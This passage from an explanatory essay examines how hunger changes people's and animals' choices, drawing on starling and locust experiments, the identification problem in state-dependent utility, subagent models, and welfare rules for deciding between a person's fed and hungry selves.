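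The defence therefore works only if researchers measure or set the state independently of the choice they want to explain. The function must also predict choices that they didn't use to build it. If a hungry Anna takes chocolate over crackers and crackers over an apple, she should take chocolate over an apple when she is equally hungry. Shabat-Simon and colleagues tested this kind of consistency with a lottery task, and hungry people contradicted themselves no more than fed people did.

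Schuck-Paim and colleagues used starlings to test a state explanation more directly. The birds chose between a large reward after a long wait and a small reward after a short one. Both gave the same amount of food per second of waiting. The researchers sometimes added a "decoy", a third option that gave half as much food per second. If a bird's values are stable, adding a worse option shouldn't make it choose either of the original two more often. Earlier researchers had found that decoys change animals' preferences, and had taken this as a sign of irrationality.

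But the decoys also affected how much the birds ate. One decoy gave more food than the other but took longer to deliver it. Because a minute passed between trials whichever option a bird chose, the larger decoy provided more food over a session. This suggested that the birds' hunger, rather than the presence of a decoy, might be changing their choices.

The researchers first left out the decoys and used extra food to imitate the difference in intake that occurred with the decoys. Birds preferred the large, slow reward more strongly when they had eaten less. Six birds then trained with the decoys, and their preferences shifted in the same direction, though the result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). In one comparison, they chose the small, fast reward more often when a decoy was present. For six other birds, the researchers used extra food to equalise intake between the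 two decoy conditions, and the apparent irrationality disappeared.

Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of the decoys themselves. Still, the hunger explanation would have failed this test if the birds had kept making inconsistent choices after eating the same amount.

The same paper offers a similar explanation for an older experiment on grey jays. Jays that had collected about 25 raisins were more willing than jays that had collected about 62 to go deep into a tube, where a jay is presumably in more danger, to get three raisins instead of one. Perhaps they took the risk because they had less food stored. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. To check, someone would have to repeat the experiment and give both groups the same number of raisins.

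The hungrier starlings leaned towards the larger, later reward, whereas Skrynka and Vincent's hungry participants became less patient. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that hunger could sensibly push an animal either way, depending on the details of the problem. Researchers can therefore predict very little about patience from knowing only that utility depends on hunger, and they have to measure the direction of the effect.

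### What choices can't show about hunger

The choices Anna makes on the spot show how she ranks the snacks within each column of her table, but not how values compare between columns. If we divided both hungry values by ten, making the apple worth 0.6 and the chocolate 1, she would make the same choices. So we can't tell from her choices whether hunger made chocolate more valuable or apples less valuable.

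Suppose Anna would pay £1 for chocolate when fed and £2 when hungry. If we use money as a common scale and conclude that chocolate is worth twice as much to her when she is hungry, we are assuming that a pound is worth the same to her in both states. But how to compare what something is worth to her across the two states is the kind of thing we were trying to find out.

A person deciding under uncertainty does compare the columns, but her choice also depends on another unknown, the probability of each state. Suppose Anna orders her five o'clock snack in the morning, before she knows whether her lunchtime meeting will include food. For each snack, she multiplies its value in each state by the probability of that state, which gives p(s)u(c, s), and adds up the results. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of being hungry, the apple is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 and the chocolate is worth 0.5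 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so she orders the chocolate.

We can now double the probability of hunger and halve both hungry values without changing their products. For chocolate, 0.5 × 10 and 1 × 5 both equal 5. The probabilities now add up to 1.5, so we divide them by 1.5, which gives a one-third chance of being fed and a two-thirds chance of being hungry. This also divides every total by 1.5, so their order stays the same.

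| | Hunger has a 1/2 chance | Hunger has a 2/3 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Apple if fed | 6 | 6 |
| Apple if hungry | 6 | 3 |
| Chocolate if fed | 4 | 4 |
| Chocolate if hungry | 10 | 5 |
| Expected value of the apple | 6 | 4 |
| Expected value of the chocolate | 7 | 4.67 |

The same is true of any order Anna could place, including "an apple if I've eaten and chocolate if I haven't", which is worth 8 under the first description and 5.33 under the second. We can't tell from her orders whether she thinks hunger is fairly likely and matters a lot, or very likely and matters less.

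Economists call this the identification problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) traces it to work by Jacques Drèze, Edi Karni and others, and illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She doesn't mind whether she has an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But if money would be worth twice as much to her with him well, because they could enjoy it together, her indifference implies she thinks the chance is 82%. Leonard Savage, whose theory of probability faced this problem, admitted that it was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

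With a projection bias of 0.8, Anna valued chocolate for a hungry afternoon at 5.2 when she was full. She would have given it the same value if she had no bias but thought she had only a 20% chance of being hungry, because the calculation is the same. Researchers who want to show that she misjudges her future wants therefore need to know how hungry she expected to be.

There are several ways to get more information:

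- **Set the probability.** If a coin toss decides whether Anna gets lunch, and she trusts the coin, only the values remain unknown. Her choices between a snack she gets only if hungry and one she gets only if fed then show how the columns compare.
- **Ask about imaginary cases.** Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derive probabilities and values together without assuming any link between a person's rankings in different states. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, such as what a person would prefer if the odds were different.
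- **Let the person influence the state.** Drèze found that choices reveal more about probabilities when people can affect what happens. For example, we could see how much trouble Anna would take to bring a sandwich in case the meeting has no food. In a later paper, Baccelli argues that the problem may be solvable even when people have no such influence.

Tsakas's own solution is to add a fact that the person cares about only because it is linked to the state. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two caterers will supply Anna's meeting, and one is more reliable than the other. Once she knows whether she has eaten, she doesn't care which caterer it was. We offer her some bets on the caterer that pay out only if she is fed and others that pay out only if she is hungry, so it doesn't matter how the two states compare.

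Suppose the bets show that she would put the chance that the reliable caterer came at 60% if she ends up fed and 30% if she ends up hungry. The coin gives that caterer a 50% chance overall, so her probability of being fed, *f*, must satisfy 0.6*f* + 0.3(1 − *f*) = 0.5. That makes *f* two thirds and her probability of being hungry one third.

The identification problem doesn't affect predictions of Anna's next order, because both descriptions predict the same one. It matters when someone claims that a meal is worth, say, five times as much to her when she is hungry.

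### A preference that outlasts the hunger

In some animals, a past state affects choices more than the present one. *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004) describes an experiment in which twelve wild-caught starlings learned to get food by pecking at two coloured keys. They met one key when they were short of food and the other after the researchers had fed them. Both keys gave identical food, and the birds earned the same number of rewards from each. When they could later choose, they preferred the key they had met when hungry.

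Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, measured how much longer birds would wait for food from a key they had encountered when hungry than from one they had encountered when fed. The key from the fed sessions always delivered food after 10 seconds, and the other took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds. With equal delays, the birds strongly preferred the key they had encountered when hungry. They became indifferent only when it took 17.5 seconds, or 75% longer, even though they had kept track of the delays.

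Locusts behave similarly. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes an experiment in which researchers gave locusts peppermint-flavoured grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry. The locusts later preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the locusts preferred lemon, so they weren't just drawn to peppermint. Chen and colleagues' mice also came to prefer a gel they had eaten after their hunger cells were stimulated.

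Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, cite similar results in pigeons and fish. They propose that an animal gives each food source a value when it learns about it, based on how much the food benefits it at that moment. Later it just compares the stored values. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, if a meal of the same size were worth 2,000 to a very hungry bird and 400 to a less hungry one, the two birds would form very different memories of it. Effort may also raise the stored value, since starlings preferred signals for food they had worked harder to get.

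Two starlings can be equally hungry and face the same two keys, yet choose differently because they learned about the keys in different states of hunger. Kacelnik and colleagues report that hunger at the time of choosing had no effect on the birds' preference. These findings are hard to explain with a utility function that depends only on the outcome and the animal's present hunger.

An economist can reply by adding the bird's learning history to its state. This explanation is testable, because the researchers set the history through training and then predict the choice from it. But a starling that waits 15 seconds for food it could have in 10 isn't getting the most food for its time. To describe it as a maximiser, we have to say that it values the key itself as well as the food the key delivers.

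Kacelnik and colleagues think the habit probably serves animals well in nature, where food tends to bring more benefit when an animal is hungry or food is scarce. Others are less convinced that natural selection favoured it for this reason. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) describes a simpler mechanism, based on limits to what an animal can compute, that performs better in the model environment that supporters of the idea had used.

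The starling results are consistent with the finding that present hunger affects which snack people choose. Both keys gave the same food, so hunger gave the birds no obvious reason to favour either. An apple and a chocolate bar differ in taste and energy, so both Anna's present hunger and her memories can affect her choice.

### Paying to swap snacks

One test of whether a person's preferences are consistent is whether they would lead her to pay money and gain nothing. Suppose Anna has a chocolate bar that she plans to eat at five o'clock. After lunch a colleague offers to swap it for an apple if she pays him 20p, and she agrees. At five he offers to swap the chocolate back for another 20p, and she agrees again. If this happens every working day, she spends £2 a week to eat chocolate she already had.

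*Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay by the researcher John Wentworth, describes preferences as provably wasting resources when they lead someone to pay to go in circles. Someone who preferred an apple to chocolate, chocolate to crackers and crackers to an apple, all in the same state, could keep paying for swaps forever. Anna would swap once in each state and then stop, starting again only because digestion had changed her state.

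Whether she wastes money depends on what she gets for it. Suppose her employer hands out a chocolate bar after lunch and an apple at five, and she eats each snack straight away. She pays 20p each time to swap, so she again spends £2 a week. After lunch she eats an apple worth 6 to her instead of chocolate worth 4, and at five she eats chocolate worth 10 instead of an apple worth 6. She is buying what she prefers at the time, as people do when they pay for heating in January and a fan in July.

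In the first case, Anna could have had the same snack at the same time for 40p less by keeping the chocolate. If she knew she would eat the snack at five and would be hungry by then, refusing the first swap maximised u(c, s), because the chocolate would be worth 10 and the apple 6. Her changing preferences therefore make her exploitable only if she also plans badly or disagrees with her later self.

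Paying for the apple isn't always bad planning. She might have expected to eat the snack right after lunch, or expected somebody to bring sandwiches at four. If not, she probably misjudged what she would want. That mistake is easy to excuse once, but harder after several weeks of losing 40p a day.

Krügel and Uhl raise the remaining possibility, that fed Anna knows she will want chocolate and disapproves. In that case, she pays 20p to make her later self eat an apple, and hungry Anna pays 20p to undo it. Each payment makes sense to the Anna who makes it, although together they achieve nothing. We can't tell from the Amsterdam snack experiment how often people would make such payments, because the researchers let participants switch for free.

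### Have Anna's preferences really changed?

We could also say that Anna's preferences change when she gets hungry and change back after dinner. At first this looks like another way of reading the same table, with its two columns treated as two utility functions instead of one.

The two descriptions differ when Anna compares plans that cover both states. Suppose she will eat one snack after lunch, when fed, and another at five, when hungry. If the value of a plan is the sum of its two snacks, her function ranks the four possible plans as follows:

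| After lunch | At five o'clock | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Chocolate | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Chocolate | Chocolate | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Apple | Apple | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Chocolate | Apple | 4 + 6 = 10 |

If one stable function describes Anna, she should rank the plans in this order whether she is hungry or fed when she considers them. The *s* in u(c, s) is the state in which she eats the snack, not the state in which she considers the plans. If she prefers apples for both snacks while she is fed, but chocolate for both while she is hungry, no single ranking of the plans fits both preferences.

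In the Amsterdam experiment, hungry people and people who had just eaten chose differently for the same future occasion. A defender of a stable utility function can say that one or both groups misjudged what they would want. If so, pointing out the mistake should bring their choices closer together. If well-informed hungry and fed people still disagreed about the same future snack, it would be better to say their preferences differed.

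In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, Macintosh (1993) argues that people sometimes have good reason to change what they want. Suppose you have no marbles and want as many of mine as you can get. I'll give you five if you come to want exactly five, and none otherwise. You can best satisfy your original desire by replacing it with a desire for exactly five.

People occasionally make themselves hungry on purpose. Someone who wants to enjoy a feast may skip lunch so that she wants the food more. A stable function can describe this too, since she is choosing how hungry to be at dinner. But most hunger isn't planned. Anna wants chocolate at five because her lunch has left her stomach, not because wanting it would serve her earlier aims. Macintosh contrasts reasoned changes of preference with those caused by involuntary chemical brainwashing or other trauma, and ordinary hunger doesn't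 fit comfortably into either group.

The starlings and locusts are a clearer case of changed preferences, because their new preferences lasted after the hunger that produced them had ended. By then the animals' bodies had returned to their earlier state and only their memories differed, so it seems strained to explain the change as a stable taste in a different state.

### One person as several agents

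A third approach treats Anna as more than one agent. Krügel and Uhl suggest that when people plan one thing and do another, we can see this as a strategic interaction between selves whose preferences alternate. In Schelling's story of a boy who wanted to toughen himself, the warm boy in the evening and the cold boy at night disagree about whether to use a blanket. Fed Anna and hungry Anna might likewise disagree about a snack. Each has a stable ranking of the options, and the state of Anna's body determines which one chooses.

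In Wentworth's model in *Why Subagents?*, by contrast, the agents share control. He imagines someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would be willing to swap for free. She behaves just like a committee of two that must agree on every trade, in which one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Such a committee never pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, since it accepts a trade only if no member loses by it.

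If fed Anna and hungry Anna formed such a committee, she would keep whichever snack she already had. Her colleague could never sell her the two swaps, because fed Anna would block the swap to chocolate and hungry Anna would block the swap to the apple. Real people switch much more readily. In Amsterdam, most of those who had planned to have fruit switched as soon as they got the chance. So a model in which control passes from one agent to another with hunger describes them better than one in which both agents have a veto.

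The essay also discusses preferences that depend on how someone got where she is. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth handles this with a hidden state, which affects later choices but which an observer can't see. This suits the starlings, since two birds that look the same can have different memories. But one bird with a memory is enough to explain the result, without several agents inside it. More generally, a committee that reproduces someone's choices is a mathematical description of them and isn't evidence that the person has several minds.

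Wentworth later changed his view of the committee. *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 follow-up, argues that the committee's members could do better by making a deal. Suppose fed Anna prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one and either apple to chocolate. Hungry Anna likes chocolate best, but also prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one. On ten days they have a bruised apple and can swap it only for chocolate, which fed Anna blocks. On ten other days they have chocolate and can swap it only for a fresh apple, which hungry Anna blocks.

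If both drop their vetoes, they still get chocolate on ten days, but on the other ten they get a fresh apple instead of a bruised one, so both are better off. If one kind of offer came up more often than the other, they could keep the deal fair by allowing only some of the more common swaps, chosen at random. A committee that made enough deals like this would come to act like a single agent with one utility function.

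Fed and hungry Anna would struggle to keep such a deal. They are never present together, and when five o'clock comes, nothing stops hungry Anna from breaking it. Agents with different beliefs may also fail to find terms that suit them both, according to the follow-up essay. Projection bias creates this problem, because fed and hungry Anna expect different things from the same future snack. So the argument gives people a reason to become more consistent, but doesn't show that they are consistent as their hunger changes.

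### Which model fits which finding?

A stable utility function fits the results of some hunger experiments well, but explaining the others requires an extra assumption or a different model.

| Finding | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry people choose tasty food over healthy food slightly more often | Stable function | Taste can have more weight in the hungry column |
| Hungry people discount health information while looking elsewhere | Stable function with incomplete information | They may value health as before but use less of what the label tells them |
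| Hungry people order more unhealthy food for a time when they will be full | Stable function with bad forecasts | They seem to misjudge how good the food will be when they eat it |
| Hungry people become less patient for song downloads | Changed preferences, if the effect is real | A song does nothing for hunger |
| Starlings and locusts prefer what they met when hungry | Changed preferences | The preference remains after the hunger has gone |
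| People who are hungry on both days still abandon fruit | Present bias or several agents | Their hunger state hasn't changed |
| Some students bind themselves against a later, sleepier choice | Several agents | They seem to expect a disagreement, though the evidence is weak |

The people who switched from fruit despite being equally hungry on both days show that a person's choices can change for reasons other than hunger. We could make u(c, s) fit their choices by adding "choosing for right now" to the list of states. But the function would then rank next Monday's snacks one way today and another way when Monday came, which is the inconsistency it was supposed to remove.

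Risky choices are the easiest for a stable utility function to describe. Most experiments found no clear effect of hunger when people gambled for money and knew the odds, so a function that ignores hunger describes those choices about as well as one that includes it. Hunger could still have a small effect, and there is less evidence on gambles for food.

The song downloads are harder to explain. An economist can fit a utility function to Anna's choices by giving her one discount rate when she is fed and another when she is hungry. But an explanation of Stigler and Becker's kind should also identify what she wants in both states that makes waiting for a song worse when she is hungry. One possibility, which Skrynka and Vincent suggest, is that hunger affects people's sense of time. If so, Anna may like songs and dislike waiting just as much as she did after lunch, but a month may seem longer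 to her.

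## Whose wishes should count, those of the hungry person or the fed one?

Just after lunch, Anna gives her packet of biscuits to her colleague Ben and asks him to refuse if she asks for any at five o'clock. At five she is hungry and asks for the biscuits. Ben reminds her of the agreement, and she replies that she has changed her mind and that they are her biscuits. She has learned nothing new since lunch.

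Economists can describe hunger's effect on choice as a state-dependent utility function, a change of preference or a handover from one agent to another. Any of these descriptions could predict that Anna will ask for the biscuits, but none settles whether Ben should give them to her.

### One reversal, two verdicts

Krügel and Uhl point out that economists give opposite advice about reversals like Anna's. Those who attribute the reversal to present bias usually treat her earlier plan as what she truly wants and her demand at five as a temptation. Their ideal is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On this view, Anna was wise to ask for help and Ben should keep the biscuits.

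Those who attribute the reversal to a change of state usually side with what the person wants later. Read and van Leeuwen, who ran the Amsterdam snack experiment, held that the relevant preferences are the ones "that will prevail when the consequences occur". On this view, Anna should have planned for what she would want when hungry, and Ben should hand the biscuits over. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin back the earlier plan in their work on present bias, but the later preference in their work with Loewenstein on projection bias.

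It is consistent to treat the two causes differently, but Ben can't tell which one changed what Anna wants. Between two and five, she got hungrier and the biscuits got closer, and a person's state never changes without time passing too. Krügel and Uhl conclude that "almost any paternalistic intervention is justifiable" on these terms. For example, a health official can call what Anna wants at five a bias, and a biscuit manufacturer can call her earlier plan one.

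Krügel and Uhl would rather treat the case as a conflict between two selves of equal standing, since a hungry person's preferences are no less authentic than a fed person's. Fed Anna makes hungry Anna go without, and hungry Anna leaves fed Anna to bear the effects on her health. They think which of them has to give way is a political question that can't be answered with economics.

One reply is that researchers can tell the two causes apart by asking people about a later occasion, both when they are hungry and when they are fed. But knowing the cause doesn't settle whose wish should count. To settle that, Ben would also have to accept that temptations count for less than plans, or that the person who eats the food should have the final say. A better reply to Krügel and Uhl is to stop relying on the labels. Anyone who wants to overrule Anna should have to identify a particular mistake she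 has made, such as a false belief about the biscuits, and not just show that she changed her mind.

### Four rules for choosing between selves

Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, treat a person as a series of selves at different times and examine several rules for deciding between them. The simplest is that the present self decides. At five o'clock that is hungry Anna, so Ben gives her the biscuits. This rule treats her as the best judge of her own good at each moment, but it means that nobody can help her keep to a plan, because her earlier instructions lapse as soon as she disagrees with them.

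Another rule gives priority to the first self who states a preference, provided that she takes responsibility for how it affects her later selves. Anna made her request after lunch, so by this rule Ben should refuse her the biscuits later. But hunger comes and goes, so which self came first depends on how far back Ben looks. If a hungry Anna had told him at noon to save her some biscuits for five o'clock, that wish would have priority over the one she expressed after lunch.

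Ben could also go by the majority. Suppose he asked Anna every hour from 8 am to 10 pm, and she wanted him to hand over the biscuits only at the four times when she was hungry. The vote would be eleven to four for refusing. Mitrouchev and Buonomo object that a majority can be badly informed and that the selves needn't count equally. In this case, most of the eleven votes come from hours when going without a biscuit is no hardship for Anna, yet each counts as much as the vote she casts at five with an empty stomach.

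The last rule is to follow whichever self reasons best. The evidence that this is fed Anna is fairly weak. She can think about her health without being distracted by hunger, but missing a meal seems to do little harm to people's reasoning, and fed people also misjudge how much they will want food later. Mitrouchev and Buonomo add that the self who reasons best may be inconsistent too. If fed Anna wants Ben to refuse on Monday but not on Tuesday, the rule gives no way to choose between those wishes.

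They find all these rules arbitrary. They think economists should first work out what makes someone the same person over time, and they find no agreement among philosophers on that question.

### Counting only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. This is more cautious than the best-reasoner rule that Mitrouchev and Buonomo attribute to them.

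Suppose Ben has an apple, some fresh biscuits and some stale ones. After lunch, Anna would choose the apple first, then the fresh biscuits, then the stale ones. At five o'clock she would choose the fresh biscuits over the apple, with the stale ones still last. She never takes stale biscuits when she could have fresh ones, so Ben can say that fresh ones are better for her. Her choices between the apple and the fresh biscuits conflict, so the rule leaves those two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, even if the person's choices do. Someone who used them to make decisions for Anna could therefore never make a series of "improvements" that ended where it started.

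To apply the rule, Ben has to separate what Anna chooses from the circumstances in which she chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel include a person's hunger when she eats in the description of the outcome, so eating biscuits while hungry is a different outcome from eating them while full. They usually treat the time of choosing as a circumstance, so Anna's hunger at that time should be one too. Anna is then choosing whether to accept the same outcome both times, which is eating biscuits at five o'clock while hungry. She rejects it at two and demands it at five, so Ben can't settle his question with the rule.

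Bernheim and Rangel accept this. Some people would trust Anna's earlier choice because she made it away from the temptation, while others would trust her later one because people can only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone can't settle which view is right.

Anna's request that Ben follow her first choice and ignore her second doesn't settle the question, because she made it in advance, at the same distance as the plan itself. If distant choices are suspect, so is her request. We could ask her who should decide which of her choices to follow, but we could then ask the same question about her answer, and so on without end.

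Bernheim and Rangel do discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, even though he knows that traffic comes from the right. His stepping out does not show that he wanted to be hit by a car. Similarly, if Anna asks for the biscuits because she wrongly thinks they are sugar-free, Ben can ignore that choice.

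The same standard can also disqualify Anna's plan. Bernheim and Rangel list wrong forecasts among the mistakes that disqualify a choice, so if Anna assumed after lunch that she would barely be hungry at five, Ben should disregard her request. This largely answers Krügel and Uhl, because the health official and the biscuit manufacturer would both need evidence of a specific error. But if Anna foresaw her hunger accurately, and at five knows what is in the biscuits, neither choice is disqualified and Ben still can't tell which one to follow.

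### Protecting opportunity

In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden judges economic systems by the opportunities they give people, without assuming that anyone's preferences are consistent. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he says that what matters is a person's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences she has when she chooses. He doesn't try to work out what Anna really prefers.

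Sugden's ideal is a "responsible agent", who treats her future preferences as her own even if she doesn't yet know them or wouldn't like them now. If fed Anna thinks this way, leaving the five o'clock decision to hungry Anna means leaving it to herself. She can still use self-command then and turn down the biscuits. Breban and Jaffro, in *Rules Within or Without*, similarly describe Adam Smith's idea of self-command as relying on a person's inner resources, not on outside constraints like Ulysses's ropes. A responsible agent doesn't want such constraints, and Sugden's formal theory gives no value to the opportunity to restrict one's own future options.

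Sugden is mainly concerned with public policy. In a market, Anna can buy a biscuit tin with a timed lock, but she can also buy a tool for opening it, or more biscuits from the shop downstairs. To make her plan binding, the government would have to ban some of those sales. Sugden thinks that an earlier Anna's wish for such a ban usually doesn't justify it.

He concedes that some people want outside enforcement, for example against brief impulses to use harmful and addictive products, and that his criterion may need changing for them, but he regards these cases as exceptional. Hunger returns every day, so it isn't exceptional, but the stakes are usually much lower than with an addictive drug. His criterion also leaves Ben free to keep his promise, because as long as the shop is open, his refusal makes biscuits less convenient without taking away Anna's opportunity to eat them.

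Protecting opportunity is less helpful when one self can use up what another wants. Krügel and Uhl imagine someone who orders a handmade surfboard in summer, knowing that in winter she would rather spend the money on a snowboard. If she is free to act on her current wishes, her summer self spends the money because she happens to shop first. Similarly, if hungry Anna finishes the packet at five, fed Anna will have none left to share with friends at the weekend, as she wanted.

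### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that a person should take all her selves into account. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he argues that someone whose values change should follow some mixture of her present values, her later ones and the ones she holds longest, rather than only one of these. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), he compares a person making a decision to the head of a group who must choose for members with different aims.

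Each self has a *local utility* for each possible course of events, which measures how much she values the whole of it and not just the part she lives through. To make a decision, the person gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average. Pettigrew calls the result her *global utility*. Suppose Anna's selves value the two possible afternoons like this:

| | Ben refuses | Ben hands over the biscuits |
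|---|---|---|
| Anna at two o'clock (fed) | 10 | 6 |
| Anna at five o'clock (hungry) | 2 | 12 |
| Anna at nine o'clock (fed) | 10 | 6 |

At five o'clock, Anna might give half the weight to her present self and a quarter each to her past and future selves. Refusal is then worth ¼ × 10 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 6, and the biscuits are worth ¼ × 6 + ½ × 12 + ¼ × 6 = 9, so Ben should hand them over. With equal weights, the biscuits are still worth more, at 8 compared with 7.33 for refusal. Two of the three selves prefer refusal, but only by 4 points each, while hungry Anna prefers the biscuits by 10.

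At two o'clock, Anna might give her hungry self a weight of one fifth and split the rest equally between her two fed selves. Refusal then scores higher, 8.4 to 7.2. The result changes when the hungry self's weight passes two sevenths, or about 29%.

According to Pettigrew, Anna should normally give every self some weight, though she may ignore one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self whose sacrifice now benefits her, or to a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly. She may also give more weight to selves with whom she identifies. These considerations can conflict. If Anna skipped pudding at lunch for her health, that counts in favour of her fed self at two o'clock. But her hungry self would have to go without the biscuits, which counts in favour of eating them.

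The original disagreement can therefore recur as a disagreement about weights. Pettigrew replies that someone who chooses for other people must give them all some weight, but needn't use the weights they would have chosen. Anna can use this reply to decide at each moment, but Ben can't learn from it whether to use her weights from two o'clock or from five.

Pettigrew has a stricter test for outsiders who want to *nudge* someone, which means steering her choice by how they present it. A nudge is legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. Refusing is blunter than nudging, but we can apply the same test. Anna favoured refusal at two o'clock. She also favours it at nine, by 8 to 7.5, if she gives half the weight to her present self and a quarter to each of her other selves. So Ben's refusal passes if "before" means two o'clock and fails if it means the moment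 just before he refuses. Pettigrew designed the test for lasting changes, such as becoming a parent, where it is clearer which values came before and which came after.

Another problem with the numbers is that Anna's choices don't show how her utilities compare between states. If we halve both of hungry Anna's utilities, refusal wins by 7 to 6 with equal weights. Krügel and Uhl report that it seemed impossible to Thomas Schelling to compare or add up the utilities of such different selves. Pettigrew devotes a chapter of his book to possible ways of comparing them. Without one, the arithmetic makes Ben's judgement look more precise than it is.

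### Does hunger distort judgement or inform it?

Knowing whether hunger had made Anna's judgement worse or better might help Ben decide, but the answer depends partly on which desires he judges by. *The Desire Machine* describes an imaginary machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. The machine looks wonderful if we judge it by the desires people have afterwards. But if we judge changes of desire by what people wanted before, almost any change looks like a mistake, including growing up. Likewise, whether Anna is hungry or fed, she can always say that the other state leads her astray.

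The paper's solution is that a desire can fit its object well or badly, as fear fits something dangerous, and that satisfying a desire does a person more good the better the desire fits. Whether a desire fits can depend on who has it, since dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for a person. If fit can also depend on a person's state, wanting food may be more fitting at five o'clock than straight after lunch. But Ben would then need a view of what is good for Anna that doesn't depend on what she wants, and Bernheim, Rangel and Sugden all try to avoid relying on such a view.

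He can make some progress by asking what Anna knows at five o'clock that she didn't know at two. She knows how unpleasant it is to wait for dinner, and probably has a better idea of how good a biscuit would taste. Both matter to whether she should eat, and fed people seem to underestimate them. She learns much less from her hunger about her body's need for energy, because its stores have barely changed since lunch. She learns nothing new from it about what biscuits do to her teeth or her weight, so if she cares less about those effects than she did at two, she has no new evidence that they are smaller.

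So Ben has good reason to believe hungry Anna when she says she needs to eat, but less reason to trust her judgment about biscuits over fed Anna's. He could offer her an apple or a sandwich. If she is happy with that, she relieves her hunger and keeps to her plan. If she still wants the biscuits because they would taste especially good right now, she may not be making a mistake, and hungry and fed Anna may just disagree about how much that pleasure is worth.

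### When is it fair to bind a later self?

How long the later self has to live with the restriction also matters. Pettigrew describes a man called Fernando, who can sign an irreversible pledge to give 10% of his pension payments to charity once he retires. He wants to sign, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he signs, he may spend decades bound by a decision he no longer agrees with. Anna only has to wait until dinner, and afterwards she will probably be glad that Ben refused. That makes her request easier to justify than Fernando's pledge. But being glad afterwards can't be enough, since people who had been through the desire machine would be glad too.

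Ben should also consider what Anna was assuming when she made the request. If she expected dinner at seven and finds out at five that she has to work until ten, she has new information and isn't just going back on her plan. He should at least ask whether she would have wanted him to refuse in those circumstances.

Ben's case for refusing is strongest if Anna has also made the same request while hungry, about some other day. She would then have agreed to the policy both hungry and fed, and would object only when the biscuits were within reach. If she has only ever made the request after lunch, Ben would be holding her to a plan she never agreed to while hungry. He should then probably remind her of the plan, offer her the apple, and give her the biscuits if she still wants them.

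## Is a person the same person when hungry?

Ben has to weigh what Anna wants when she is fed against what she wants when she is hungry, which can make her seem like two people. People talk about themselves this way too. Someone who snaps at a friend before dinner may apologise by saying that she isn't herself when she's hungry.

Someone who says she is a different person when hungry could mean three things, and only one of them would make her a different person in the strict sense. Philosophers call that sense *numerical identity*, which means being one and the same individual. Mitrouchev and Buonomo distinguish it from *qualitative identity*, or exact resemblance. Two copies of a newspaper can resemble each other exactly and be two newspapers, while the copy you bought this morning is the same one tonight even if you have stained it with coffee.

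The apology could also be about character, meaning that hunger makes her less patient or kind than usual. Or it could be about ownership, meaning that she admits she wanted to snap but feels that the urge came from her empty stomach and wasn't really hers.

Experiments suggest that missing a single meal changes a person's character very little. In March and Gluth's study, hunger changed only a few food choices in every hundred, and in Häusser and colleagues' study, students gave a stranger only seven cents less before lunch than after it. If those results are typical, Anna at five o'clock is very much like Anna at two, though more interested in chocolate and perhaps more irritable.

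Experiments can't answer the question about numerical identity in the same way, because two individuals can behave alike and one individual can change a great deal. To answer it, we need a theory of what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another.

### The animal that missed lunch

The philosopher Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism, which lasts as long as processes such as breathing, circulation and metabolism keep it alive. On this view, Anna was once an embryo and would still exist in a vegetative state, although she couldn't think in either condition.

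A missed lunch doesn't end Anna's life in this sense. Hunger helps keep an animal alive because it makes the animal look for food before its stores run out. If Anna never wanted to eat, she would be less likely to exist next year.

The best-known objection to the bodily view involves a transplant. Suppose surgeons move Anna's cerebrum, the large upper part of her brain, into another living body, and the person who wakes up there has all her memories and her character. The bodily view implies that Anna is the animal left behind without a cerebrum. The philosopher David Shoemaker and many other people find this hard to believe.

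If Anna were hungry when surgeons moved her cerebrum into a new body, her empty stomach would stay behind. So would her hypothalamus, including its AgRP neurons, because it isn't part of the cerebrum. If the new body had just eaten, someone who thinks Anna goes wherever her memories go would say she had become full without eating. Olson would say she had stayed behind with an empty stomach. Neither uses her hunger to decide where she is.

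### How many wants would have to change?

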